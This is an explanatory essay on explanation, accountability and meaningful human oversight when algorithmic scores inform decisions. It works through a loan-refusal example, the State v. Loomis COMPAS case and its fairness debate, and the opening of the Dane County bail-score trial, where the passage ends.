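# Explanation and accountability when AI supports human decisions

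## What AI-supported decisions are, and what explanation and accountability mean

An AI-supported decision is one a person makes after receiving a score, a recommendation or an opinion from an AI system. Judges make such decisions when they read a risk score before sentencing. So do doctors who look at a model's diagnosis, recruiters who work down a ranked list of candidates, and officials who investigate a benefits claim because software flagged it. Some writers call this augmented decision-making. The debate is about what the people affected can demand to know and who must answer for a wrong decision.

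A woman applies to her bank for a loan, and the loan officer who opens her file sees a risk score of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bank's guidance is to refuse any application that scores above 0.60. The officer signs a refusal, and the bank sends her a letter citing her high debts. Neither of them knows that one of those debts belongs to another customer with the same name. The woman is the affected person, meaning the person the decision is about, and the officer is the decision-maker. The bank is the deployer because it put the scoring system to use, and the software company that built the system is the developer.

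### Who takes the decision

The same letter could have come from different processes. The bank's website might have compared the score with the limit and sent the refusal without any employee seeing it. Or the officer might have treated the score as advice, noticed that the debt did not match the applicant's payslips, and phoned her to ask about it. Or he might have signed without weighing the score, because he had eighty files to clear that day and had to write a case to his manager for every override. An outsider reading the file could not tell whether the officer had weighed the score or only signed, because the file would contain his signature either way.

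Lawyers use the phrase "meaningful human involvement" to distinguish AI-supported decisions from solely automated ones. The UK's statutory provision on *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), whose amended form came fully into force in February 2026, treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks such involvement. The law firm Travers Smith, in *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, says the reviewer must have the discretion to alter the result, not just rubber-stamp it.

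Formal discretion is not enough by itself, though. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that a person can intervene only if she understands when something has gone wrong and has the power to act on it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy regulator, adds that the reviewer must be able to overrule the system without fear of repercussions, according to the summary in Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025). Meaningful involvement therefore needs a person with the information, time and authority to reach a different result. Many workplaces seem to fall short of that. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment software and found that they often relied on the tools alone, without effective oversight, as the law firm A&O Shearman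 reported in *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*.

The score is cheap and quick, but the better reason to use it is that unaided human judgement has faults of its own. Two loan officers can read the same file differently, one officer can be harsher on a bad day, and prejudice can affect a decision without showing in the paperwork. People are also poor at explaining their own decisions. The philosopher Alex John London has argued that medicine often relied on treatments before anyone understood why they worked, and he sees no reason to hold AI to a higher standard. The fair comparison for a scoring system is therefore how loan officers actually decide, including their inconsistency and prejudice.

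People do have one advantage over an automated process: they can consider information that a form leaves out. The Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (2023) gives the example of a student with no credit history who might qualify for a special offer and can tell an adviser so in person. An automated process may have no place to enter that fact. The advantage is lost if the adviser only signs off on the system's output.

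### What it is to be accountable

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Much of the later work on algorithms has adopted this definition, which is narrower than the everyday sense of "accountability" as almost any kind of good conduct.

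If the woman complains to a financial ombudsman, the bank has to give an account of how it reached the refusal. The ombudsman can ask why nobody checked the debt and find that somebody should have. Bovens insists that consequences must at least be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because it would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still get people redress.

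Much of what organisations call accountability fails this test. A bank that publishes a description of its scoring model is being transparent, but no particular forum has to examine the description. If the bank consults customer groups before buying the model, it gives them a say but does not have to justify itself to them afterwards. Strict instructions control loan officers but do not by themselves require anyone to explain anything.

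Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union, which face at least five kinds of forum: elected politicians, courts, auditors and inspectors, professional peers, and interest groups or the public. He doubts that the last always counts as a forum, because such groups often cannot pass judgement or impose consequences. Each forum has its own standards, so an organisation can satisfy one and fail another. A court asks whether a decision was lawful, while a medical tribunal asks whether the doctor did what a competent doctor would do.

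Forums have the reverse difficulty, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to what an organisation does that an outsider can hardly tell who did what. A forum can hold the organisation itself to account without identifying any individual. It can blame the person at the top for what everyone below did. It can hold every member answerable for the whole, which Bovens thinks is rarely fair. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, which he considers the most morally adequate approach, though it takes the most work. A bought-in AI system makes all this harder because some of the contributors work for the developer, a separate company that may have no duty to answer to the bank's forums.

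Accountability is easy to confuse with responsibility, which can be causal, moral or legal. Whoever merged the two customers' records is causally responsible for the refusal, because the score would have been lower without that mistake. The officer is morally responsible only if he could have known that something was wrong and could have acted on it. Legal responsibility depends on the statute or contract, and a court may make the bank pay even if no employee did anything blameworthy.

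Accountability is a procedure whose tasks, according to the political scientist Johan Olsen, include establishing the facts and assigning causality and responsibility (quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*). It differs from blame, so a bank can be fully accountable for a refusal that turns out to be correct, and somebody can be to blame for a bad refusal that nobody ever has to account for. Some philosophers also fear responsibility gaps, which are harms for which it seems no one can fairly be held responsible.

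### What it is to explain

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) defines explaining something as communicating information that lets an audience reach a justified understanding of it, not just a feeling of understanding. What counts depends on what the audience can follow and what it wants to do. In Lazar's example, someone who wants to build a Lego model of Hogwarts like another builder's needs to hear how that builder did it, step by step.

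Lazar gives three reasons why AI systems are hard to explain. Companies keep them secret, they have too many parts for any one person to survey, and a model that has learned its own patterns from data may use relations among so many variables that even experts cannot say what the patterns are. A court order could end the secrecy but would do little about the other two problems.

An explanation can be about one output (why did this woman score 0.73?) or about the whole model (how does it score people in general?). The philosopher Kathleen Creel calls these run transparency and functional transparency, and adds structural transparency, which is knowing how the code produces the results. Someone can have one without the others. For example, the bank might know that large debts raise the score but not know why this customer's debts raised it so much.

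There are also two ways to get an explanation. The developer can build an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow from inputs to output, such as a short decision tree or a scorecard that adds a set number of points for each missed payment. Or the developer can use an opaque model and then apply a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation. One common form is feature attribution, which gives the amount by which each input raised or lowered the output. For example, debts added 0.20 to the score and a short credit history added 0.08. Another is the counterfactual explanation, which gives a change that would have altered the output. For example, with debts €4,000 lower, the score would have been under 0.60. A third technique builds a simpler model with explicit rules and checks how often its outputs match those of the original.

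A post-hoc explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not state what in fact produced the output. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, would still let an institution decide with a complex model and explain its decisions with simpler rules, much as a bureaucracy explains itself by rules that only roughly describe its practice. That seems reasonable for telling people how they will generally fare, but less so for answering someone who complains about a particular refusal. Complaints tend to come from unusual cases, where the simpler rules are most likely to give a different result from the model.

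Even a faithful account of the score explains only why it was 0.73, and the woman asked why the bank refused her. Vredenburgh distinguishes a causal explanation, which identifies what caused a result, from a normative one, which gives the reasons that are supposed to justify it. "Your debts raised the score" is a causal explanation. To justify the refusal, the bank would also have to explain why debts of that sort are a good reason to refuse a loan, and the officer would have to explain why he acted on the score.

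### Who needs the explanation

The officer, the woman and an auditor would each ask for something different.

The officer wants to know whether to trust this score for this customer. His goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A general accuracy figure helps him only a little. A line showing which debt drove the score might have led him to check the payslips again.

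If the refusal was correct, the woman may want recourse, which means finding out what she could change to get the loan next year. If it was wrong, she may want contestation, which means challenging the decision and having the bank reverse it. US lenders have to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes, but "high debts" doesn't help her until she can see which debts the bank meant. Stewart (2026) makes this complaint about explanation in general in *Beyond Explanation*. A person who learns that her score was 0.73 cannot check the figure, try other inputs or produce evidence against it.

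Stewart supports this with 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among those that had ended, complainants with at least partial access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and those with none succeeded in 1 of 11. This gap probably overstates the effect of access. Stewart warns of strong selection effects, and the coding also biases the comparison in the same direction. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the complainants could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and people who can do that tend to have better cases to begin with.

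Vredenburgh thinks evidence without reasons is not enough either. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, applied for several service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants do not have a lawyer in the family and would not have known how to interpret the score.

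An auditor wants the scores and outcomes of thousands of applicants, broken down by group, along with the error rates and a record of how often officers overrode the system. She can do little with a single refusal. *What goes into an explanation?*, a guide by the UK regulator, the ICO, lists six types of explanation, many of them useful to an auditor. Most people would call only one of them, the rationale, an explanation. The others cover who is responsible and whom to ask for a human review, what data was used, and what the organisation did about fairness, safety and wider impact.

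### What is morally at stake

People who disagree about these systems mostly weigh the same considerations differently: accuracy and harm, equal treatment, respect for people who are owed reasons, the decision-maker's own judgement, and legitimate authority.

Those who think explanation matters little put accuracy first. London argues that if an opaque system misses fewer tumours, insisting on an explainable one harms patients. Buijsman (2026) replies in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that the accuracy that matters for patients is that of the final decision, which a person makes with the system's advice. He cites an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% of the time with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time. The advice didn't help because they mostly stuck to their first answer when they disagreed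 with it. People can also make the opposite mistake, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's advice against other evidence or their own better judgement.

Judging hotel reviews is very different from reading scans, so the experiment supports few conclusions about doctors. It does show that we can't infer the quality of decisions from the quality of the advice. But Buijsman concedes that where an opaque system does lead to better results in use, an argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it.

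A credit score applies the same rule to everyone, which is sometimes equal treatment. But a flawed score harms applicants at every bank that buys it, while a prejudiced loan officer harms only the applicants he handles. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that one can find such bias in the pattern of outcomes without understanding the model. She is right, but an applicant, unlike an auditor, doesn't see that pattern.

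Some accounts focus on what the applicant is owed. Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to put one's interests to those in charge, plan around the rules, and get mistakes corrected. In Kafka's *The Trial*, Josef K. can do none of this because nobody will tell him the charge. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Behrends, Basl and Grant focus instead on how the decision-maker deliberates. They argue that using automated systems sometimes violates a duty of consideration towards the people concerned.

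Others doubt that these arguments establish a right to an explanation. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people want are difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems, and would rather judge the systems by their outcomes. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, consider a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly aimed. Much of the disagreement is about whether people lose anything by not being given reasons when the reasons would not have changed the outcome. Vredenburgh would say yes, at least when people cannot avoid the institution and it greatly affects their lives.

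The officer also has a stake, because his name is on the letter. Gaube and colleagues warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, and an officer with eighty files and a suspicious manager is close to that position. Buijsman proposes that the system no longer draft the decision. Software that flagged a debt whose address did not match the customer's would help the officer, and he could still explain the refusal in his own terms, even if nobody could explain the software.

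Lazar is concerned with power. He argues that those who govern others must do so for good ends, in the right way, and with the right to do it, and that the public must be able to tell whether they meet these conditions. He imagines a town that picks a hundred litter constables by a secret computer draw and keeps no record. If a constable orders a passer-by to pick something up, she cannot prove that she is a constable, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any authority. On this view, those who govern owe explanations mainly to the political community, and about whole systems more than single decisions. This fits a court or a welfare office better than one bank among many.

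We can apply these ideas to an actual decision by asking four questions: who knew what, who could have decided differently, what was explained to whom, and who answered for it. In the loan case, the officer knew the score but not where the debt came from. He could have refused to sign, though that would have caused him some trouble. The letter's explanation to the woman was that her debts were too high. Nobody has answered for the mistake, because she does not yet know about it.

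## State v. Loomis: a secret risk score in sentencing

Unlike the loan applicant in the previous section, who never learned that anything had gone wrong, Eric Loomis knew his risk score, had a lawyer, and took his complaint to the Wisconsin Supreme Court. A judge had cited the score when sending him to prison, and Loomis objected that nobody would tell him how a private company had calculated it. *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) rejected his appeal but limited how judges can use such scores.

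The score came from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a tool that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. Experts designed its formula by hand, so it isn't a machine-learning model, but it raises the same problem because the company keeps the formula secret.

### The sentence

Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences. He denied any part in the shooting and said he had only driven the car afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three, on the understanding that the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

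The judge then ordered a presentence report, which gives the court background on a defendant. The report included a COMPAS assessment. The company Northpointe built COMPAS to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders. It uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce three scores from 1 to 10, for the risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. Loomis scored high on all three. The report also contained a warning that risk scores were "not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or whether someone goes to prison.

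The prosecutor urged the judge to use the scores anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. The two sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half years.

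Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment. He also said the judge did not know whether the software had compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge answered that the score had only corroborated his findings and that he would have given the same sentence without it.

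### What the court decided

Loomis argued that using the score to sentence him violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because he could not check its accuracy, it described a group rather than him as an individual, and it took his sex into account.

To support his accuracy claim, Loomis cited earlier cases in which judges had sentenced people using reports that the defendants could not see. He said he was in the same position because Northpointe treated the weights in its formula as a trade secret. The court disagreed because Loomis had seen the same assessment as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record (twelve earlier arrests, for example). He could correct those answers and argue that the score was wrong.

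The court took the argument about groups more seriously. COMPAS compares a person with others who have similar histories, so someone who has never been violent can still get a high score for violence. The court thought this would raise due-process problems if the score decided the sentence. But judges can depart from the score, just as Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases.

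Loomis and the state disagreed about how the software used sex. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state thought it compared men with men and women with women. The court held that using sex made the scores more accurate, and it did not need to find out which account was right.

No justice dissented. Judges in Wisconsin may consider a COMPAS score, but they may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge has to give other reasons that support the sentence independently. And every presentence report with a COMPAS score must carry written warnings:

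- The developer has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately put minority offenders in higher risk categories.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population. Such tools need constant monitoring and updating.
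- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

The sentencing judge had not known of these cautions, but the court upheld his sentence because he said the score had made no difference.

### Discounting a score that nobody in court understands

These warnings give a judge reason to doubt a score of 9, but they don't help her decide whether it is too high for this defendant, or by how much. Freeman (2016) argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court had failed to protect defendants' due-process rights.

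A judge doesn't always need the formula, though. If a study had found that 60% of Wisconsin offenders who scored 9 were arrested again within two years, she could use that figure much as a doctor uses a blood test without knowing its chemistry. New York had tested COMPAS on its own offenders and found its accuracy satisfactory, but Wisconsin had not done such a test. Loomis's judge therefore had neither the formula nor the local error rates.

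Even with error rates, the judge would not have known how to combine the score with the rest of the file, as the court wants judges to do. He said that the score reinforced what he had already concluded from Loomis's record. It could do so only if it reflected something besides the record. According to Northpointe's guide, the scores rest largely on criminal history, in which case he was counting the same arrests twice. But Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of the formula from public data and concluded that it may depend less on criminal history than people would expect. If they are right, the score gave the judge new evidence, but nobody could have told him what it showed.

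The court also relied on the judge's statement that he would have given the same sentence anyway. He may have been right, but he could not redo the decision without having seen the score, and people are often wrong about what influenced them. The score was also no use to him unless it influenced his decision, and in that case Loomis had good reason to want to check it. A later trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, examined the separate question of whether scores improve judges' decisions.

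Two justices agreed with the result but had concerns. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, a distinction that is hard to apply without knowing what the score contains. Justice Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Northpointe offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused without giving a reason. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. In Bovens's terms, the court was the forum, and it turned away the one party that could have explained the score, although Northpointe might well have kept the weights secret. The EU's highest court later gave trade secrets less protection in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

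Abrahamson wanted judges to assess the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record in each case. This would have given appeals courts something to review. But judges would have needed information for that assessment that her own court had failed to get.

### ProPublica and the developer

Seven weeks before the ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, in which Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people. The court cited their analysis when it explained its warning about minority offenders.

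ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and looked up who was arrested for a new crime within two years. They treated a medium or high score (5 or above) as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The table gives the results for Black and white defendants. Its first two rows are calculated from ProPublica's counts.

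| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Given a medium or high score | 59% | 35% |
| Medium or high score, among those not arrested again | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Low score, among those arrested again | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Arrested again, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica objected to the disparities in the third and fourth rows. Black defendants who were not arrested again were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have had a medium or high score, and white defendants who were arrested again were much more likely than black ones to have had a low score. Northpointe pointed to the last row in reply. A medium or high score was followed by a new arrest about equally often in both groups, so it meant roughly the same thing for black and white defendants.

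Northpointe also objected that counting medium scores as predictions of reoffending inflated the false alarms. This objection matters little, because Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that a large gap remained with a much higher cut-off. A more serious problem is that ProPublica kept too many reoffenders in its data. Correcting this lowers the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). The correction hardly changes the error rates in the third and fourth rows, but it affects the last row, on which Northpointe relied.

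Separately from its findings on error rates, ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, after adjusting for age, sex, earlier crimes and later arrests. Rudin and colleagues think the adjustment for age was faulty, and that once they remove the effect of age, COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race. But they had no data for two of the five groups of questions behind the scores, and they accept that they cannot verify their reconstruction. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, applied causal methods to the ProPublica data and concluded that race raises the score. The company could publish its formula, but it has not, and researchers have argued about the contents for ten years.

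### Why both sides could be right

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that ProPublica and Northpointe were both right because they were measuring different things. Chouldechova showed that the two measures are connected by an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend.
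- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high-risk who go on to reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labelled low-risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labelled high-risk.

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and 50% of group A and 30% of group B reoffend. The tool works equally well for both groups in Northpointe's sense, because 60% of the people it flags as high risk in each group reoffend (a PPV of 0.6). It also misses 40% of the reoffenders in each group (an FNR of 0.4).

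In group A, 500 people reoffend and 500 don't. The tool labels 300 of the reoffenders high-risk. Those 300 must be 60% of everyone it labels high-risk, so it labels 500 people high-risk, including 200 who don't reoffend. The false positive rate is therefore 200 out of 500, or 40%.

In group B, 300 people reoffend, and the tool labels 180 of them high-risk. By the same reasoning, it labels 300 people high-risk in total, so 120 are false alarms. But 700 people in this group never reoffend, so the false positive rate is 120 out of 700, or about 17%.

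Although nobody has treated the groups differently, a person who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be labeled high-risk in group A as in group B. We could lower group A's false positive rate to 17%, but if the tool still catches 300 reoffenders there, about 78% of the people it labels high-risk in group A must reoffend, against 60% in group B. The same label would then indicate a different risk in each group. If we instead keep the PPV at 0.6, the tool has to miss about 74% of group A's reoffenders, up from 40%. This conflict arises whether the predictions come from a tool or a judge's instinct, unless the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

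Researchers call Northpointe's measure, equal PPV, predictive parity. They call ProPublica's measure, equal false positive and false negative rates, error rate balance. Calibration is stricter than predictive parity in one way, because it requires every score from 1 to 10 to mean the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. Statistical parity requires the tool to label the same share of each group high-risk, regardless of who reoffends. Chouldechova found that COMPAS was roughly calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at most cut-offs, but had unbalanced error rates at every cut-off.

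Publishing the formula would not tell us which kind of equality defendants are owed. Rudin and colleagues showed this with a model that predicts reoffending from age alone. Anyone can understand it, yet by ProPublica's measure it is as unfair as COMPAS. ProPublica answered Northpointe that the defendant's view of the score differs from the judge's. A judge wants to know how likely a person with a high score is to reoffend, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely he is to get a high score anyway. When a high score can add years to a sentence, the defendant's question seems at least as important as the judge's, but that is a moral argument, and access to the software would not settle it.

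The base rate, p, is also a problem because the data record arrests rather than crimes. If the police arrest Black residents more often for the same conduct, the data overstate Black defendants' base rate, and some predictions count as correct only because of how the police made arrests. That would also weaken Northpointe's defence, because its PPV uses the same arrests. Critics of equal error rates reply that earlier arrests do predict reoffending, and that equalising the error rates would mean releasing more dangerous people. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai answer that this supposed harm is itself measured with biased arrest data. They are right, but they also say that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes, and without such data it is hard to know how large the bias is.

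### The case for interpretable models

Knowing the formula would still have helped Loomis. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts and hospitals should use models that people can follow, and should not use opaque ones with explanations added afterwards. Her main exhibit is a model that a computer found in the Broward County data:

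- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports that rule lists of this kind were right 66.5% of the time, on average, on defendants whose data had not been used to build them, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. Neither is impressive, since predicting "no arrest" for everybody would have been right about 55% of the time. These rules would probably also have predicted an arrest for Loomis, given his twelve earlier arrests. But he would have known why, and his lawyer could have told the judge that the prediction added nothing to the criminal record the judge already had.

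Rudin also thinks that post-hoc explanations are inherently unreliable. An explanation that always matched the model would be the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and one that is right 90% of the time is wrong for one defendant in ten. An explanation can also match the model's output but give the wrong reasons. Because race is correlated with age and criminal history, a separate model might reproduce a score by using race even if the original model didn't use it. Conversely, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers manipulated two popular feature-attribution methods on recidivism data so that an unfair model looked fair.

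An open model is also easier to combine with other facts and to check for mistakes. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know that. She calculates that if clerks get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of COMPAS questionnaires, which have 130-odd items, will contain an error. This probably overstates the problem, because the developer, now called equivant, says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of those items concern a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score. Rudin and colleagues count 26 of the items, plus two ages, in the general score. At the same error rate, about a quarter of those scores would contain a mistake, which is still a lot when people's freedom depends on them.

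Rudin considers a rule banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how well interpretable models did on the same task. The obvious objection is that companies would have less reason to do the research, because they cannot charge much for a four-line model that a judge could memorise. Rudin replies that academics and charities would do it, or that governments could pay a lump sum for a model and publish it. She admits that good interpretable models take more skill and computing effort to build, and that many organisations lack the staff.

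Rudin argues that an interpretable model can often find the patterns that others believe only complex models can find, and says she has yet to meet a high-stakes problem that needed an opaque one. The recidivism evidence supports this less than it appears to, for two reasons. First, Rudin says COMPAS would be interpretable if the company published it, so the comparison shows that short rules can match a secret formula, not that they can match a neural network reading scans. Second, the comparison counts only right and wrong predictions, which can hide real differences between models. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) gave a statistical model ten extra facts about each offender. The share of correct predictions barely changed, but the model got better at ranking people from least to most risky. A court that wanted good rankings might therefore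 get worse ones from three short rules, though it could still use a longer model and publish it.

### Whether human judges are any more open

The philosopher John Zerilli and his co-authors have argued that critics of opaque algorithms apply a double standard. We cannot inspect a judge's brain, and we accept the everyday reasons a judge gives for a sentence even though they may not be what moved him. On this view, we should ask AI systems for the same kind of reasons rather than a full account of their inner workings. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had a similar worry about people, noting that many decisions in criminal justice rest on a judge's intuition or an officer's habits, and it saw risk scores partly as a remedy.

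The argument gets stronger if human judgement is also less accurate. In an earlier experiment, laypeople who read short descriptions of Broward County defendants predicted new arrests correctly 62% of the time, close to COMPAS's 65%. Lin and colleagues got much the same result when they repeated it. But the participants had learned after every guess whether they were right, which judges seldom do. When Lin and colleagues removed that feedback and asked about violent crime, which is much rarer, people were right 60% of the time and COMPAS 89%. The 89% overstates COMPAS's skill, because predicting that nobody would be violent does about as well. Rankings are a better test. With fuller information on another set of offenders, the half whom people considered riskiest included 58% of those who reoffended, while the half that a different commercial tool rated riskiest included 74%. The participants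 were paid online volunteers, so these results don't show how well judges would do.

The double-standard argument is convincing against anyone who would ban a model merely for being complicated. It is a much weaker defense of COMPAS, which is opaque because Northpointe chose to keep it secret. Unlike a judge, who cannot publish the workings of his mind, the company could have published the model's weights.

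Judges, unlike the software, also have to give reasons in open court. The defence can dispute those reasons on the spot, and a higher court can overturn a sentence that rests on improper ones. The reasons may be incomplete, but lawyers can hold the judge to them. If a judge says that unemployment counts against one defendant, the next lawyer can ask why it did not count against another.

Loomis's sentencing involved both an opaque person and an opaque machine. The judge gave the risk score as one of his reasons but could not explain the score itself. Even someone who accepts the ordinary reasons judges give could object to that.

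### Risk scores in court since 2016

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017, so there has been no national ruling, and states have set different rules. At the time of the Wisconsin decision, Kentucky required judges to consider a defendant's risk assessment at sentencing, and Washington required it if one was available. Indiana's supreme court encouraged judges to use such tools, while West Virginia left the matter to each judge. California passed a law in 2018 to replace cash bail with risk assessments, but voters rejected it in a 2020 referendum.

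Courts still use the scores despite the controversy. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report that courts and parole boards across the United States use them, and that judges consult them on bail and sometimes on sentences. *Algorithmic fairness* describes judges and parole boards as increasingly reliant on them over the past decade.

ProPublica's figures describe people whom one Florida county scored in 2013 and 2014, mostly to decide whether to release them before trial. A judge in another state can't use them to determine how often today's tools are wrong. She would need recent error rates from her own state, broken down by group.

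## The Dane County trial: judges with and without a risk score

Nobody could check whether the COMPAS score had changed Loomis's sentence. Across many cases, though, researchers can compare the decisions judges make with and without a score. A Harvard-led team did this at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, between 2017 and 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) calls it the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions.

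### The hearing and the score

Soon after an arrest in Dane County, a court commissioner (the researchers mostly say "judge") sets the terms on which the person can go free until trial. A signature bond only requires a signed promise to return to court, while cash bail requires the arrestee to deposit money first. Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes the hearing of a man accused of punching a woman and taking her phone when she called 911. He had also missed a court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash, and the defence asked for a signature bond. The commissioner thought it was "a close call", followed the risk score and ordered a signature bond.

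That score was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which courts in more than 25 US states use. It rates the risk that an arrestee will miss a court date and the risk that he will commit a new crime before his case ends, each from 1 to 6. It also flags an elevated risk of violent crime. It uses the arrestee's age and nine facts about his criminal history and charges, but not his race or sex.

Unlike COMPAS, the PSA has a public formula that anyone can work out on paper. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Imai, 2025), a talk about the trial, shows the points. For example, a 21-year-old arrested for a non-violent offence might have another charge pending, one misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date last year. He would get 3 points for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction, 1 for the missed date and 2 for his age. The total of 7 converts to a new-crime score of 5. A second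 formula combines the scores with local considerations, such as the county's resources, and recommends a signature bond or cash bail. The commissioner is free to ignore the recommendation.

The PSA is therefore the kind of interpretable model that Rudin wants courts to use. The trial tested whether giving judges such a score improves their decisions, which even an easily understood score may not do.

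A court employee numbered the cases as they came in. The commissioner got a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them only if the case number was even. In every case, the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes the lawyers described the person's job, family and ties to the area.

Imai and colleagues and Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2025) both analyse 1,891 people from the first year of the trial, 948 with the printout and 943 without. Ben-Michael and colleagues say this sample is around 40% of the trial's cases. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results of the full trial, which followed people for two years.

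### The mistakes that leave no record

A commissioner can err by giving a signature bond to someone who goes on to commit a crime, or by demanding cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Court records show the first mistake but not the second, because nobody learns what a person with cash bail would have done on a signature bond. If he isn't arrested again, he may have been harmless or may have been in jail because he couldn't pay. The decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe, which statisticians call the selective labels problem.

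Randomising the printout avoids part of the problem. The table uses the first-year counts for new crimes and shows each result as a share of all cases in its group.

| | Without the score | With the score | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% | −1.1 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% | +0.7 |
| Cash bail, would have committed a crime on a signature bond | unknown | unknown | +1.1 |
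| Cash bail, would not have | unknown | unknown | −0.7 |

We can fill in the last column because people were assigned to the two groups at random. Apart from luck, the same share of each group would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. If that share is 70%, then 17.6% of the group without the score had to post cash unnecessarily, because only 52.4% got a signature bond and stayed out of trouble. With the score, the figure is 70 minus 53.1, or 16.9%. If the true share is 65%, the figures are 12.6% and 11.9%. The difference is 0.7 points in both cases, so we can calculate the change in unnecessary cash bail without knowing the total amount.

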